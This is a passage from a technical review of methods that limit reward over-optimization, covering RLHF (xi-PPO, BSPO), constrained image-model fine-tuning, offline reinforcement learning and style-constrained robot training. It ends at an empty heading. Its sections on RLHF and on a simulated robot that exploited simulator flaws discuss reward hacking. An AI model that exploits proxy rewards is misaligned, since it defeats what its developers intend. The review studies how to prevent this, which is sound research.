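In the exact theory, PPO with the right reward weights and the right KL ceiling would reach the same policy as ξ-PPO. Moskovitz and colleagues searched the weights fairly, trying ten combinations for PPO, as many runs as they had used to find the proxy points. But they varied only the reward weights, and the KL target was 0.5 in the listed settings. A better KL target might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

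They suggest that adjusting the weights during training is itself an advantage, because training with the weights fixed at the optimal multipliers may not reach the solution. In the exact problem, a KL term removes this difficulty by breaking ties between policies, so any remaining advantage would have to come from how a neural network trains.

ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO when both ran for three times the usual number of steps, which gives some support to the adaptive weights. But one of the three ξ-PPO runs became unstable after about twice the usual training time. Its METEOR score dropped below the target, and quality fell too.

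The targets also had to be fairly accurate. With targets 10% lower, quality improved faster at first but leveled off sooner. With targets 10% higher, training ignored the KL term and over-optimized the rewards.

The method's cap on its multipliers helps explain this. In μ-PPO, each multiplier stays between 0 and 1, and the weight on the KL term is 2 minus their sum. If both targets are out of reach, both multipliers approach 1, the KL weight approaches zero, and training maximizes reward alone. ξ-PPO allows multipliers between −1 and 1 but has the same problem at the upper end. A cap on the multipliers protects against an unreachable target only if the KL term keeps its weight.

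To avoid the initial runs, Moskovitz and colleagues also tried searching for the targets during a single training run. The method trains toward a few pairs of targets, checks the quality at each, and replaces the worst pair with a more promising one. The search took 256,000 training steps, compared with 1.28 million for ten initial runs of 128,000 steps each. The quality was good, but the range of achievable targets was small, so the search may have started near a good pair. The search also beat PPO after the researchers added BLEU, a measure of word overlap, as a third reward. But BLEU is one of the six measures in their quality score, so that test is less independent.

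The biggest limitation is the automatic score used to measure quality. In one test conversation, a speaker had just failed to get into New York University, and the reply in the transcript was "I am really sorry to hear that." The ξ-PPO model replied "What did you do?", and the PPO model asked what the speaker was trying to hide. Neither is a good answer, and a small difference in the score is weak evidence of which model people would prefer.

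### A re-test on a larger model

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* re-tests ξ-PPO on the chatbot Alpaca-7B. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters, used instead of human raters, labeled 30,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxy models with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters on these labels. They then ran PPO without a KL penalty several times, noted where the gold reward began to fall, and used the most cautious of these points as the target.

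ξ-PPO kept the proxy reward near the target, but the gold reward continued to change. The researchers conclude that the proxy reward alone may not show when over-optimization begins. That is a real difficulty for proxy points, because many policies can have the same average proxy reward and very different true rewards.

In the exact problem, though, only one policy meets the target with the smallest possible divergence. If the gold reward keeps changing while the proxy reward stays constant, training hasn't settled on that policy. The researchers did find the method unstable, with response lengths that varied unpredictably, so the result counts more against the training procedure than against the objective. One re-test, run by the developers of a rival method, is weak evidence either way.

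Their own method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), is meant to keep the policy to text on which the reward model is reliable. They gave the reward model a second output, which predicts the next token in the reward model's training responses. A token counts as unsupported if this output gives it a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. During reinforcement learning, BSPO assigns a very low value to any text that continues from an unsupported token, so the policy learns to avoid such tokens. The values of supported tokens stay the same as long as the policy keeps to supported text.

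To check whether this identifies unreliable scores, the researchers paired responses from ordinary PPO training with the original model's responses to the same prompts. They then measured how often the proxy and gold models scored the same response higher.

| PPO run | Agreement, supported responses | Agreement, unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
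| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

The proxy was only slightly better than chance (50%) on responses with unsupported tokens. The share of such responses grew during training, as the explanation from the earlier gold-model experiments predicts.

The researchers criticize KL penalties and reward targets because both keep the policy near its starting point regardless of where the reward model is accurate. A response can be close to the starting model's usual output and still get an unreliable score, while a much better response with a reliable score may be too far away. In their experiments, BSPO's gold reward kept rising at KL divergences where the gold reward of KL-penalized runs had already begun to fall.

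Another test of BSPO used GPT-4o as the judge instead of a gold model. After 158 training steps, the BSPO model beat the original model in 61.5% of comparisons. Ordinary PPO won 46.8%, down from 50.8% at step 79. A method that uses the lowest score from several reward models won 51.8%. This test did not include ξ-PPO, so it gives no further evidence on reward targets.

BSPO handles unreliable scores well, but it does much less to preserve the reference policy. Its exact solution always picks the supported token with the highest value. In the four-response example, if the reward model's data cover only the first three responses, the policy gives the third one every time, at a divergence of 1.90 nats. If the data also include the fourth response and the reward model still overrates it, the policy always gives that one. Developers can add a KL penalty to BSPO, and would need to if their goal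 includes staying close to the reference policy.

### Image models with several floors

Khalafi and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, to minimize KL divergence while keeping rewards above set minimums. They measured the divergence over the whole denoising process because computing it between the final images was impractical during this kind of training. The divergence over the process is at least as large as the divergence between the final images, so the objective can also penalize changes that have no visible effect.

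In one experiment, a model trained only on MPS, a score for how much people would like an image, produced harsh, oversaturated pictures, a familiar problem with image rewards. The researchers added two rewards, one for low saturation and one for low local contrast. When all three rewards had equal fixed weights, training mainly improved the two new ones, and the MPS score fell. When each reward had a required minimum instead, the model came close to meeting all three.

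The other experiment used four scores for image quality and human preference: MPS, HPS, PickScore and an aesthetic score. With equal weights, the model overfitted to some scores and neglected others, especially HPS. With floors, each score rose to about its required level, and the model stayed closer to the original. Training with floors took 64 minutes instead of 60.

Each floor in this second experiment was half a standard deviation above the original model's average. That is an increase from 5.24 to 7.01 for MPS, but only from 21.15 to 21.48 for PickScore. Some of the difference in KL may come from these modest floors, because training with fixed weights doesn't stop at a set reward level.

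Khalafi and colleagues argue that existing methods can't guarantee a model with all the desired properties. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because the only baseline gave every reward a weight of 0.2. Fixed weights equal to the final multipliers should in theory produce the same model. The experiments do show that the developer doesn't have to find those weights by trial and error, which is a considerable advantage with four rewards on different scales.

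They also varied the floors on saturation and contrast, in standard deviations above the original model's average, while training on either MPS or PickScore.

| Floors on saturation and contrast | KL when training on MPS | KL when training on PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.177 | 0.136 |
| 0.5 | 0.296 | 0.109 |
| 1.0 | 0.332 | 0.293 |

Raising a floor can never reduce the smallest possible divergence, because every model that meets the higher floor also meets the lower one. The drop from 0.136 to 0.109 must therefore come from imperfect training or noisy measurement. The researchers write that models typically met floors of up to 1.0 with minimal violations, but in the strictest PickScore run, the contrast reward missed its floor by 0.66 standard deviations. (Anyone who implements the method should also reverse the sign of the published multiplier update, which raises the multiplier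 when the reward is above its floor.)

### More than one reference, or a poor one

Khalafi and colleagues also extended the closeness objective to several reference models by minimizing the largest divergence from any of them. The solution is a weighted product of the references, and training determines the weights.

Suppose two models answer an ambiguous question immediately 90% of the time, and a third does so 10% of the time. An equally weighted product of the three models answers immediately 67.5% of the time. It is 0.19 nats from each of the two similar models but 0.96 nats from the third. Minimizing the largest divergence instead gives a policy that answers immediately 50% of the time and is 0.51 nats from each model.

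One experiment combined five versions of Stable Diffusion this way, each trained on a different reward. Equal weights lowered some rewards by up to 30%, on a scale where 100% is the level reached by the model trained on that reward alone. The learned weights improved all five rewards.

A reference's quality matters more when it is the only one. In *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning*, Gao, Zha and Zhou (2025) trained image models to maximize reward minus a penalty for distance from the real data, estimated from samples. They compared this with penalizing distance from a pretrained model. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, the two methods did about equally well when the pretrained model was good. When it was poor, staying close to the data worked much better, and the same was true for small photographs.

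Both methods used a weighted sum, but a poor reference is at least as much of a problem under a reward floor. Once the policy meets the floor, training only makes it imitate the reference more closely, including any faults that the reward doesn't measure.

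## Learning from a fixed dataset

Sometimes the only reference is a dataset of past behavior, such as a hospital's treatment records or a fleet's driving logs. In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns from such a dataset without trying any actions itself. Each record contains a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The policy that produced the records is called the behavior policy, and it may be a mixture of many people or programs. Learning offline avoids dangerous experiments, but the system can't discover its mistakes by testing its actions.

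### Why unrecorded actions look too good

Many methods learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A discount factor $\gamma$, for example 0.99, reduces a reward's weight with each step into the future. In Q-learning, the training target for a recorded step with reward $r$ is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The maximum covers every action in the next state $s'$, including actions that nobody took there. For those actions, the network has to extrapolate from other records. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error.

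Suppose the next state has ten actions. The data contain only one of them, which is worth 1, and the learner estimates its value correctly. The other nine are worth 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten averages 1.55. It belongs to a worthless action 79% of the time, so a policy that picks the highest estimate earns 0.21 on average.

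The 1.55 also becomes part of the target for actions that lead to this state. If we ignore the discount, the learner would prefer those actions to a recorded route whose true value is 1.3. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the errors tend to be larger for actions that are rare in the data, and that value estimates can explode after many such updates.

This is over-optimization with the value estimate as the proxy, and it can happen even if every recorded reward is accurate. An agent that can act would try the overrated action, get no reward and correct the estimate. To test how much this matters, Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents to control a simulated hopping robot, using the same algorithm and the same growing dataset. Only one agent chose the actions that went into the dataset, and the other did much worse in every trial.

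One agent trained on a million steps from an expert failed because it soon preferred actions the expert had not taken. More data may not help. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) gave an agent increasing amounts of expert data for a simulated running robot. The agent's returns stayed negative, while its value estimates were large and positive.

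### Penalties for leaving the data

A reward-first method maximizes the estimated value but penalizes departures from the behavior policy $\pi_b$:

$$\text{maximize } \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \beta\, D\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi_b(\cdot|s)\big).$$

*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) introduced a framework called BRAC to compare methods that penalize a policy for departing from the data. The penalty can apply to the policy alone, or it can also reduce the value estimates. In the second case, an action gets a lower value estimate if it leads to states where the policy would depart from the data.

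Wu and colleagues ran experiments on four simulated robots, with five datasets for each, collected with partly trained policies and varying amounts of noise. KL divergence and two other measures of distance worked about equally well, and penalizing the value estimates as well as the policy was slightly better. They also tested BEAR, a method from Kumar, Tucker and colleagues that adjusts the penalty with a Lagrange multiplier. At the recommended limit, the multiplier kept rising because the policy almost never met the constraint. A well-chosen fixed weight did slightly better than the adjusted one.

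The penalty weight is hard to choose. Wu and colleagues chose it by running the trained policies in the simulator, which a developer with only a dataset can't do. The value estimates couldn't be used instead, because high estimates did not reliably indicate a good policy. *BRAC+* (2021) shows that the estimates can still diverge under this kind of penalty.

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a much simpler method, TD3+BC. It adds a behavior cloning term to TD3, an existing algorithm for continuous actions:

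$$\text{maximize } \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \text{data}}\big[\lambda\, Q(s, \pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2\big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{2.5}{\text{average } |Q|}.$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the single action the policy chooses. For a policy with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, the squared distance equals the forward KL up to a scale factor and an additive constant. The objective has the same form as the reward-floor Lagrangian, except that $\lambda$ comes from a formula rather than from a required reward.

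The formula keeps the balance the same if every reward doubles, because $Q$ doubles and $\lambda$ halves. But adding a constant to every reward changes the balance, which would not happen with a fixed weight. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to the reward at every step adds 100 to every value at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the values averaged 100 before, $\lambda$ halves and the policy imitates more, even though the best actions stay the same.

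Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. They used three simulated robots with five datasets each, ranging from random to expert behavior. On each dataset, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. Summed over all 15 datasets, TD3+BC scored 979, compared with 595 for behavior cloning and 975 for the best competing method, which is much more complicated.

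TD3+BC's gain over cloning depended heavily on the data. On a mixture of mediocre and expert walking, it raised the score from 12 to 101. On expert data for the other two robots, cloning scored above 100 and TD3+BC added less than a point. On random data, both methods did badly. Changing the constant from 2.5 to 2 or 3 made almost no difference, but 1 and 4 hurt performance on some tasks. The trained policies also had occasional episodes much worse than their average.

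Conservative Q-learning (CQL) makes its value estimates cautious by lowering them for actions the policy favors and raising them for recorded actions. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, give the reduction for one update as $\beta\,(\pi(a|s)/\pi_b(a|s) - 1)$. Averaged over the policy's actions, this is $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_b$.

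### When most of the data are poor

A penalty on divergence pulls the policy toward both good and bad actions in the data. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with actions that are points on a plane. The best action is (0, 0), and an action's value falls with its squared distance from that point. The 10,000 recorded actions center on (2, 2), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction.

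About 27 of those actions should lie within 0.5 of the best one, so the data cover it. But the TD3+BC formula gives $\lambda = 0.25$, and the policy chooses (1.6, 1.6), only a fifth of the way from the center of the data to the best action. The value estimates are exact in this problem, so the cloning term causes the entire shortfall.

A support constraint asks only that the behavior policy take an action often enough, and leaves the policy free to choose among such actions. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues define it as

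$$\pi(a|s) = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \pi_b(a|s) < \varepsilon.$$

Suppose the behavior policy picks uniformly at random among ten actions, only one of which is good. A KL limit of 0.51 nats lets the learned policy take the good action at most half the time, while a support constraint with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ lets it take that action every time.

In another state, the same KL limit can be too loose. If the behavior policy takes a safe action 95% of the time and a dangerous one 5% of the time, a limit of 0.51 nats lets the learned policy take the dangerous action 38% of the time. Singh and colleagues argue that realistic data often have both kinds of state. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a highway in many different ways, some of them bad.

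One experiment used a maze with wide rooms, where the recorded behavior was mostly aimless, and narrow hallways, where it was careful. CQL got stuck in the rooms when its penalty was strong and hit the hallway walls when the penalty was weak. A modified version of CQL, which approximates a support constraint, succeeded 80% of the time.

Support constraints are harder to enforce than to define, because a developer has to estimate how likely each action was. In larger mazes with noisy data, two earlier support-based methods, including BEAR, scored 0. CQL scored 55 in the medium maze and 42 in the large one, while a modified version of CQL scored 73 and 53. Wu and colleagues had found no clear benefit from support matching on their robots, perhaps because noise there varied the states more than the actions taken in any one state.

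A support constraint, like BSPO's limit to supported text, does not rule out bad actions that appear in the data. The data do at least include what happened after those actions.

Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025) avoid estimating probabilities in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method allows any action within a certain distance of a recorded one, and the distance is larger around poor actions, where there is more to gain from searching. They report state-of-the-art scores on standard benchmarks and better results than with other kinds of constraint when data are noisy or scarce.

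Mao and colleagues also prove that a limit on divergence caps the return at the behavior policy's return plus a margin. This margin is very large for long tasks. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a limit of 0.01 nats, it is 14 times the highest possible return. The maze and the example on the plane are therefore better evidence than this bound that poor data hurt these methods.

### Imitating the best data

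Imitation-first methods avoid unrecorded actions by training only on recorded ones. The simplest method ranks trajectories by total reward and clones the top 10%. This selection sets a minimum total reward for every trajectory. By the conditioning theorem, of all the distributions that meet this minimum, the selected one is closest to the data.

Selecting records by outcome also selects for luck. Suppose a safe action always earns 1, while a gamble earns 10 with a probability of 5% and otherwise earns nothing, for an average of 0.5. The data contain both actions equally often. The top 10% of records are then one-quarter winning gambles and three-quarters safe actions, and a policy cloned from them averages 0.875. If the developer keeps only the top 2.5%, all the records are winning gambles, and the cloned policy averages 0.5, less than the behavior policy's 0.75.

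Return-conditioned models train on all the data instead of discarding most of it. The best known, Decision Transformer, learns to predict the recorded action from the recent history and the total reward that followed. At test time, the developer asks for a high total. In the gambling example, asking for 10 makes the model always gamble, and asking for 1 makes it always play safe. As with any reward floor, the developer has to know which level is sensible.

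Advantage-weighted regression gives every record a weight. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much more total reward an action brings than the behavior policy averages in that state. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, start from the KL-budget form: maximize the expected advantage while limiting the average KL divergence from the behavior policy. The solution is an exponential tilt in each state:

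$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\pi_b(a|s)\, e^{A(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}.$$

The next step trains a network $\pi$ to match this target by minimizing forward KL. Only one term of the divergence depends on $\pi$, and substituting the tilt turns it into an average over recorded actions:

$$-\sum_a \pi^*(a|s) \log \pi(a|s) = -\frac{1}{Z(s)}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_b}\big[e^{A(s,a)/\beta} \log \pi(a|s)\big].$$

This is the ordinary cloning loss with a weight on each record. At $\beta = 1$, an action 2 points better than average has a weight of 7.4, and one 2 points worse has a weight of 0.14. The published method drops $1/Z(s)$, which changes how much each state counts but not the ideal policy within a state. As $\beta$ grows, all the weights approach 1 and the method becomes ordinary cloning, as *CAWR* (2025) notes for this family of methods.

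The derivation takes reward as the objective, and the resulting training method is imitation. In practice, unlike TD3+BC, training with this method never requires the value of an action that is not in the dataset.

The weights can still favor lucky actions, depending on how the developer estimates the advantage. In the gambling example at $\beta = 1$, a policy trained with weights based on each action's average return chooses the safe action 62% of the time. With weights based on single observed returns, it chooses the gamble 99.8% of the time, because one win has a weight of about 10,000. Peng, Kumar and colleagues reduce this problem by capping the weights and using less noisy estimates of the return. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a related method, learns values from recorded actions only, then clones those actions with similar weights.

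The approach is still in use. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a garment-folding robot that took first place in the online round of a 2026 competition and second in the offline round. Its developers limited each advantage to between −2 and 2 and sampled the recorded frames in proportion to $e^A$, so the best frames appeared up to 55 times as often as the worst. The system also had many other parts, so its ranking doesn't show how much the weighting contributed.

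### Models that can represent varied behavior

If half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the action with the smallest average squared distance from the data is driving straight into it. Diffusion policies, which generate actions or whole plans the way diffusion models generate images, avoid this averaging and can reproduce both ways around the obstacle.

Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Maximize Your Diffusion*, fine-tune such a model in the KL-budget form, maximizing reward within a limit on divergence. They combine reinforcement learning, preference optimization and further imitation of the highest-reward samples. The imitation step excludes samples to which the original model assigns low probability, so it resembles filtered cloning with a support constraint. They also apply the approach to flow matching, a related way of turning noise into data.

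The fine-tuned models improved on the originals across a range of simulated control tasks, though the gains tapered off after two or three rounds. The researchers tried two reinforcement learning algorithms and kept whichever performed better, so the reported gains may be somewhat overstated. The results show that a good imitation of the data is a useful starting point, but they don't show whether reward or closeness is the better objective.

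### The behavior policy's return as a floor

A hospital might accept a new treatment policy only if it is very unlikely to do worse than current practice. Safe policy improvement expresses this as a floor on the true return $J$:

$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_b) - \zeta \quad \text{with probability at least } 1 - \delta,$$

where $\zeta$ is a small permitted loss. The objective is still to maximize the return. With closeness as the objective, the solution would be the behavior policy itself.

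The learner has to use the same limited data to judge whether a new policy meets the floor. Suppose current practice earns 50, and the estimate for a new policy is 55 with a standard error of 4. The 95% lower bound is 48.4, which is below 50, so the policy fails the test at $\zeta = 0$. With four times as much data and the same estimate, the bound would be 51.7 and the policy would pass. One cautious method, SPIBB, changes the probabilities only of actions with enough records and copies the behavior policy for the rest.

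Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in an environment with no randomness and finitely many states, Q-learning restricted to recorded actions produces a policy that does at least as well as the behavior policy from any recorded state. The guarantee holds without a statistical margin because repeating a recorded action in the same state always gives the same result. In a random environment, an action recorded only once may have succeeded by luck.

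Singh and colleagues show that when a policy needs to stay close to the data in some states and depart from it in others, a single penalty weight for all states must be large to meet a strict safety requirement. A weight that large leaves the policy little room to improve.

A learner trained with a KL penalty still needs to be cautious about rare actions. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) studies learners that maximize reward minus a KL penalty, using data from the reference policy. A learner that treats its estimates as exact can lose a constant fraction of the highest possible return when the penalty is weak and many actions appear rarely in the data. A pessimistic learner, which subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each estimate, avoids this failure.

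Liu also finds, up to logarithmic factors, how much data the pessimistic learner needs when the penalty is strong. Halving the error takes twice as much data, but doubling the length of the task takes eight times as much at the same $\beta$. The penalty has to be so strong that the ideal policy never makes an action more than about twice as likely as the reference does, so the result applies only to cautious improvements on the reference.

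### Which data favor which method

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the methods then available did worse on Atari games than the policy that had collected the data. Later methods did much better, but so did improved forms of cloning. The table averages D4RL scores that Singh and colleagues report for three robots. The replay data come from a policy that was still learning, and the mixed data combine mediocre and expert trajectories.

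| Method | Replay data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning everything | 26.9 | 71.7 |
| Cloning the best 10% | 59.7 | 104.3 |
| Decision Transformer | 62.0 | 100.8 |
| TD3+BC | 62.4 | 99.6 |
| IQL | 70.9 | 95.9 |
| CQL | 72.6 | 101.9 |

When the data contain many complete expert trajectories, cloning the best 10% of trajectories does as well as any other method in the table. It falls 13 points behind CQL on the replay data, where good actions are scattered among trajectories that are poor as a whole. If one trajectory starts well and another finishes well, a method that learns a value function can combine the two good halves, while a method that selects whole trajectories has to imitate the bad halves too.

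Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the worst-case guarantees of the two approaches. Let $S$ be the number of states, $H$ the effective length of the task and $N$ the number of records. $C$ is the largest factor by which the best policy takes some action in some state more often than the data do, so perfect expert data have $C = 1$. If the total reward is at most 1, the bounds on the loss are, without constants and logarithms,

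$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C-1)H}{2} + \frac{SH}{N}, \qquad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{CSH}{N}} + \frac{CSH}{N}.$$

With 100 states, a length of 50 and a million records, perfect data give bounds of 0.005 for cloning and 0.076 for offline reinforcement learning. If $C$ increases to just 1.02, the bound for cloning rises to 0.505, while the bound for offline reinforcement learning barely changes. More data would not reduce cloning's extra loss, because cloning reproduces the expert's mistakes.

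Even with near-expert data, reinforcement learning can outperform cloning if only a few states require precision. For example, a robot can approach an object in many ways but has to close its gripper correctly. Rewards help the learner find good-enough actions for the approach, while cloning uses its data to reproduce the expert's exact choices. Reinforcement learning can also help if the learner starts from different situations than the expert did.

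One experiment compares expert data with an equal amount of noisy data, which includes failed attempts. The table shows success rates on simulated robot-arm tasks.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the data. The noisy recordings show what happens after a mistake, which expert recordings rarely do because experts make few mistakes. Cloning benefits less from the noisy recordings because it would also learn to repeat the failures.

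The two methods were more evenly matched on human demonstrations. CQL did better at hammering (78.1% against 71.0%), cloning did better at opening a door (86.3% against 79.1%), and they were about equal at handling a pen. All these CQL results required careful tuning, which the researchers did without running the policy. Before tuning, CQL generally did no better than cloning. Cloning is therefore the safer choice for a developer with good demonstrations and no reliable way to tune. Reinforcement learning is worth the extra work when the data are mixed or noisy and the rewards are informative.

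## Robots and game-playing agents

A robot that practices in a simulator can discover its own mistakes, unlike a learner with a fixed dataset, but its reward is still incomplete. Developers can easily write a reward for walking at a given speed, but it is much harder to write one for walking smoothly and without wasting energy. Recordings of people and animals show this kind of movement, so developers often combine a task reward with imitation.

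### A reward for style

In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to follow speed commands. When rewarded only for following these commands, the robot moved by violently vibrating its legs against the ground, which worked only because the simulator was inaccurate. They judged this motion too violent to try on a real robot.

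They compared two remedies. One was an existing hand-designed reward with 13 style terms, most of them penalties for unwanted movements. The other was a style reward learned from 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German shepherd. The table shows the results in simulation. Cost of transport is mechanical power divided by weight times speed, so a lower value means more efficient movement.

| Reward | Speed at a command of 0.8 m/s | Cost of transport | Speed at a command of 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport |
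|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.82 | 8.00 | 1.61 | 5.18 |
| Task and hand-designed style | 0.88 | 1.37 | 1.67 | 1.41 |
| Task and learned style | 0.77 | 0.93 | 1.52 | 1.12 |

The learned style used the least energy, and the robot went slightly slower than commanded. When the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s, the robot changed gait from a pace to a canter, as a dog does.

The learned style reward comes from a method for computer animation called adversarial motion priors. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, train a second network, the discriminator, to output 1 for two successive states from the recordings and −1 for two successive states from the policy. With $D$ as the discriminator's output, the style reward is

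$$r_s = \max\!\big(0,\; 1 - \tfrac{1}{4}(D - 1)^2\big),$$

and the policy maximizes a weighted sum of task and style, $w_g r_g + w_s r_s$. The discriminator looks at states because motion capture doesn't record motor commands. The policy can therefore mix and adapt the recorded movements instead of following one clip.

The weights are hard to interpret, because the discriminator changes during training. If the policy's movements matched the recordings perfectly, the discriminator's best output would always be 0, and the style reward would be 0.75. But a clumsy policy would get the same 0.75 from an untrained discriminator that outputs 0. Peng, Ma and colleagues gave task and style equal weights in all their tasks, while Escontrela and colleagues used 0.35 for task and 0.65 for style. A developer can't tell from either pair of weights how much task performance the robot will lose.

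### ConsMimic: style as the objective

Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, make imitation the objective and set a floor on task performance. Their method, ConsMimic, solves

$$\text{maximize } \; v_s(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_g(\pi) \ge \alpha\, v_g^*,$$

where $v_s$ and $v_g$ are the policy's expected total style and task rewards, $v_g^*$ is the best achievable task value, and the developer chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This is the reward-floor form, with a style score in place of KL divergence. The researchers designed it for imperfect demonstrations, such as recordings of people walking on flat ground for a robot that has to climb stairs.

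Nobody knows $v_g^*$ in advance, so training begins with a warm-up on the task reward alone. The resulting policy's average task value is the first estimate of $v_g^*$. The estimate then rises whenever the policy does better and never falls. This keeps the floor at a fraction of a value the robot has already achieved, although the estimate is likely to be a little too high because it is the best of many noisy measurements.

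Rescaling the reward doesn't change which policies meet a floor of this kind, but adding a constant to it can. If the best policy earns 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.9, the robot can give up 1 point for style. If the developer adds 10 to every policy's total, it can give up 2. And if the best policy earns −10, the floor is −9, which no policy can reach.

Errors in the task reward also affect the floor. Moskovitz and colleagues set their floors where a reward stops being a good guide, whereas ConsMimic sets its floor close to the highest reward it has found. If the policy finds an exploit during the warm-up, the reward from that exploit determines the floor. This would probably do little harm with the leg-vibrating robot. Judging by average forward speeds alone, the policy with the learned style earns at least 93% as much speed reward as the vibrating one, so a floor of 90% still allows a natural gait.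 But if an exploit earned ten times as much reward as the intended behavior, a 90% floor would rule out the intended behavior.

To enforce the floor, ConsMimic uses a primal-dual update but passes the multiplier $\lambda$ through a sigmoid function, $\sigma(\lambda) = 1/(1 + e^{-\lambda})$. The policy update then uses the combined advantage

$$A = \sigma(\lambda)\,\tilde A_g + \big(1 - \sigma(\lambda)\big)\,\tilde A_s,$$

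where $\tilde A_g$ and $\tilde A_s$ are the normalized task and style advantages. Both weights stay between 0 and 1, which prevents the very large updates that a growing multiplier can cause.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up the exact saddle point, the joint optimum for policy and multiplier, for stability. The ratio of the task weight to the style weight is $e^\lambda$ instead of the exact Lagrangian's $\lambda$. The difference matters little if training settles with the task value exactly at the floor, since some $\lambda$ still gives the right ratio. But if the robot easily exceeds the floor, the exact multiplier falls to zero and only style counts. With the sigmoid and a multiplier that can't go below zero, the task keeps at least half the weight.

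### What ConsMimic achieved

The researchers tested three robots in simulation, with demonstrations that fit the tasks to varying degrees.

| Robot | Tasks | Demonstrations | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | reach a target pose | wavy paths | 0.9 |
| ANYmal, four-legged | move forward or sideways at a commanded speed | mostly forward trotting | 0.7 |
| GR1, humanoid | walk on flat ground, stairs or stepping stones | walking on flat ground | 0.9 |

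ConsMimic's baselines were training on the task alone and training with a fixed weight that gave style a 0.2 or 0.5 share of the total. Over five runs per task, ConsMimic earned nearly as much task reward as task-only training. It also imitated the demonstrations better than every baseline that could do the task. The 0.5 weight led to the closest imitation, but the humanoid then failed on stairs and stepping stones.

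The comparison is limited because it includes only two fixed weights, and a weight between or below them might have matched ConsMimic. ConsMimic also has a setting to choose, $\alpha$, and the researchers used a different value for ANYmal than for the other two robots. ConsMimic's advantage is that a developer can understand $\alpha$ before training as the share of task performance that the robot has to keep.

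They varied $\alpha$ only on the Franka arm. At 1.0, the arm did not imitate the demonstration, as the exact theory predicts, because a floor at the maximum lets the demonstration only break ties. At 0.9, it reached the target efficiently with some of the demonstrated waviness, and at 0.8, it fully adopted the demonstrated style while still meeting the floor. On this task, a change of 0.2 covered the whole range from no imitation to full imitation.

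A separate problem was mode collapse, in which the humanoid tended to repeat one part of the walking cycle that the discriminator rated as similar to the recordings. Wen and colleagues averaged the style reward over each movement and its mirror image, which raised a symmetry score from 0.78 to 0.81 on flat ground and from 0.64 to 0.72 on stepping stones. Requiring a minimum level of task performance would not have fixed this on its own, because the fault was in how the style reward measured similarity to the recordings.

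They also ran the forward-walking policy on a real ANYmal robot, without further training. The robot walked forward and back at 2 m/s for eight rounds. It used 14.5% less mechanical work than under a task-only policy (1,143 joules instead of 1,337), and its feet stayed in the air for 0.37 seconds per step instead of 0.28.

The energy saving of 194 joules is uncertain. The reported spreads are 450 and 515 joules, and if these are standard deviations over the eight rounds, the saving is smaller than its standard error of about 240 joules. The researchers also didn't run a fixed-weight policy on the real robot, so the hardware test is evidence about adding demonstrations and doesn't show whether a task floor works better than a well-chosen weight.

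ConsMimic's developers point out that it can't separate the good features of a demonstration from the bad ones. This can be a problem if the demonstrator was at a disadvantage, for example because of a clumsy control interface. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes a method for such cases that rewards progress toward the goal instead of copying actions. A real robot arm trained this way picked up and placed an object in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for an arm trained by imitation.

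### Direct comparisons of the two forms

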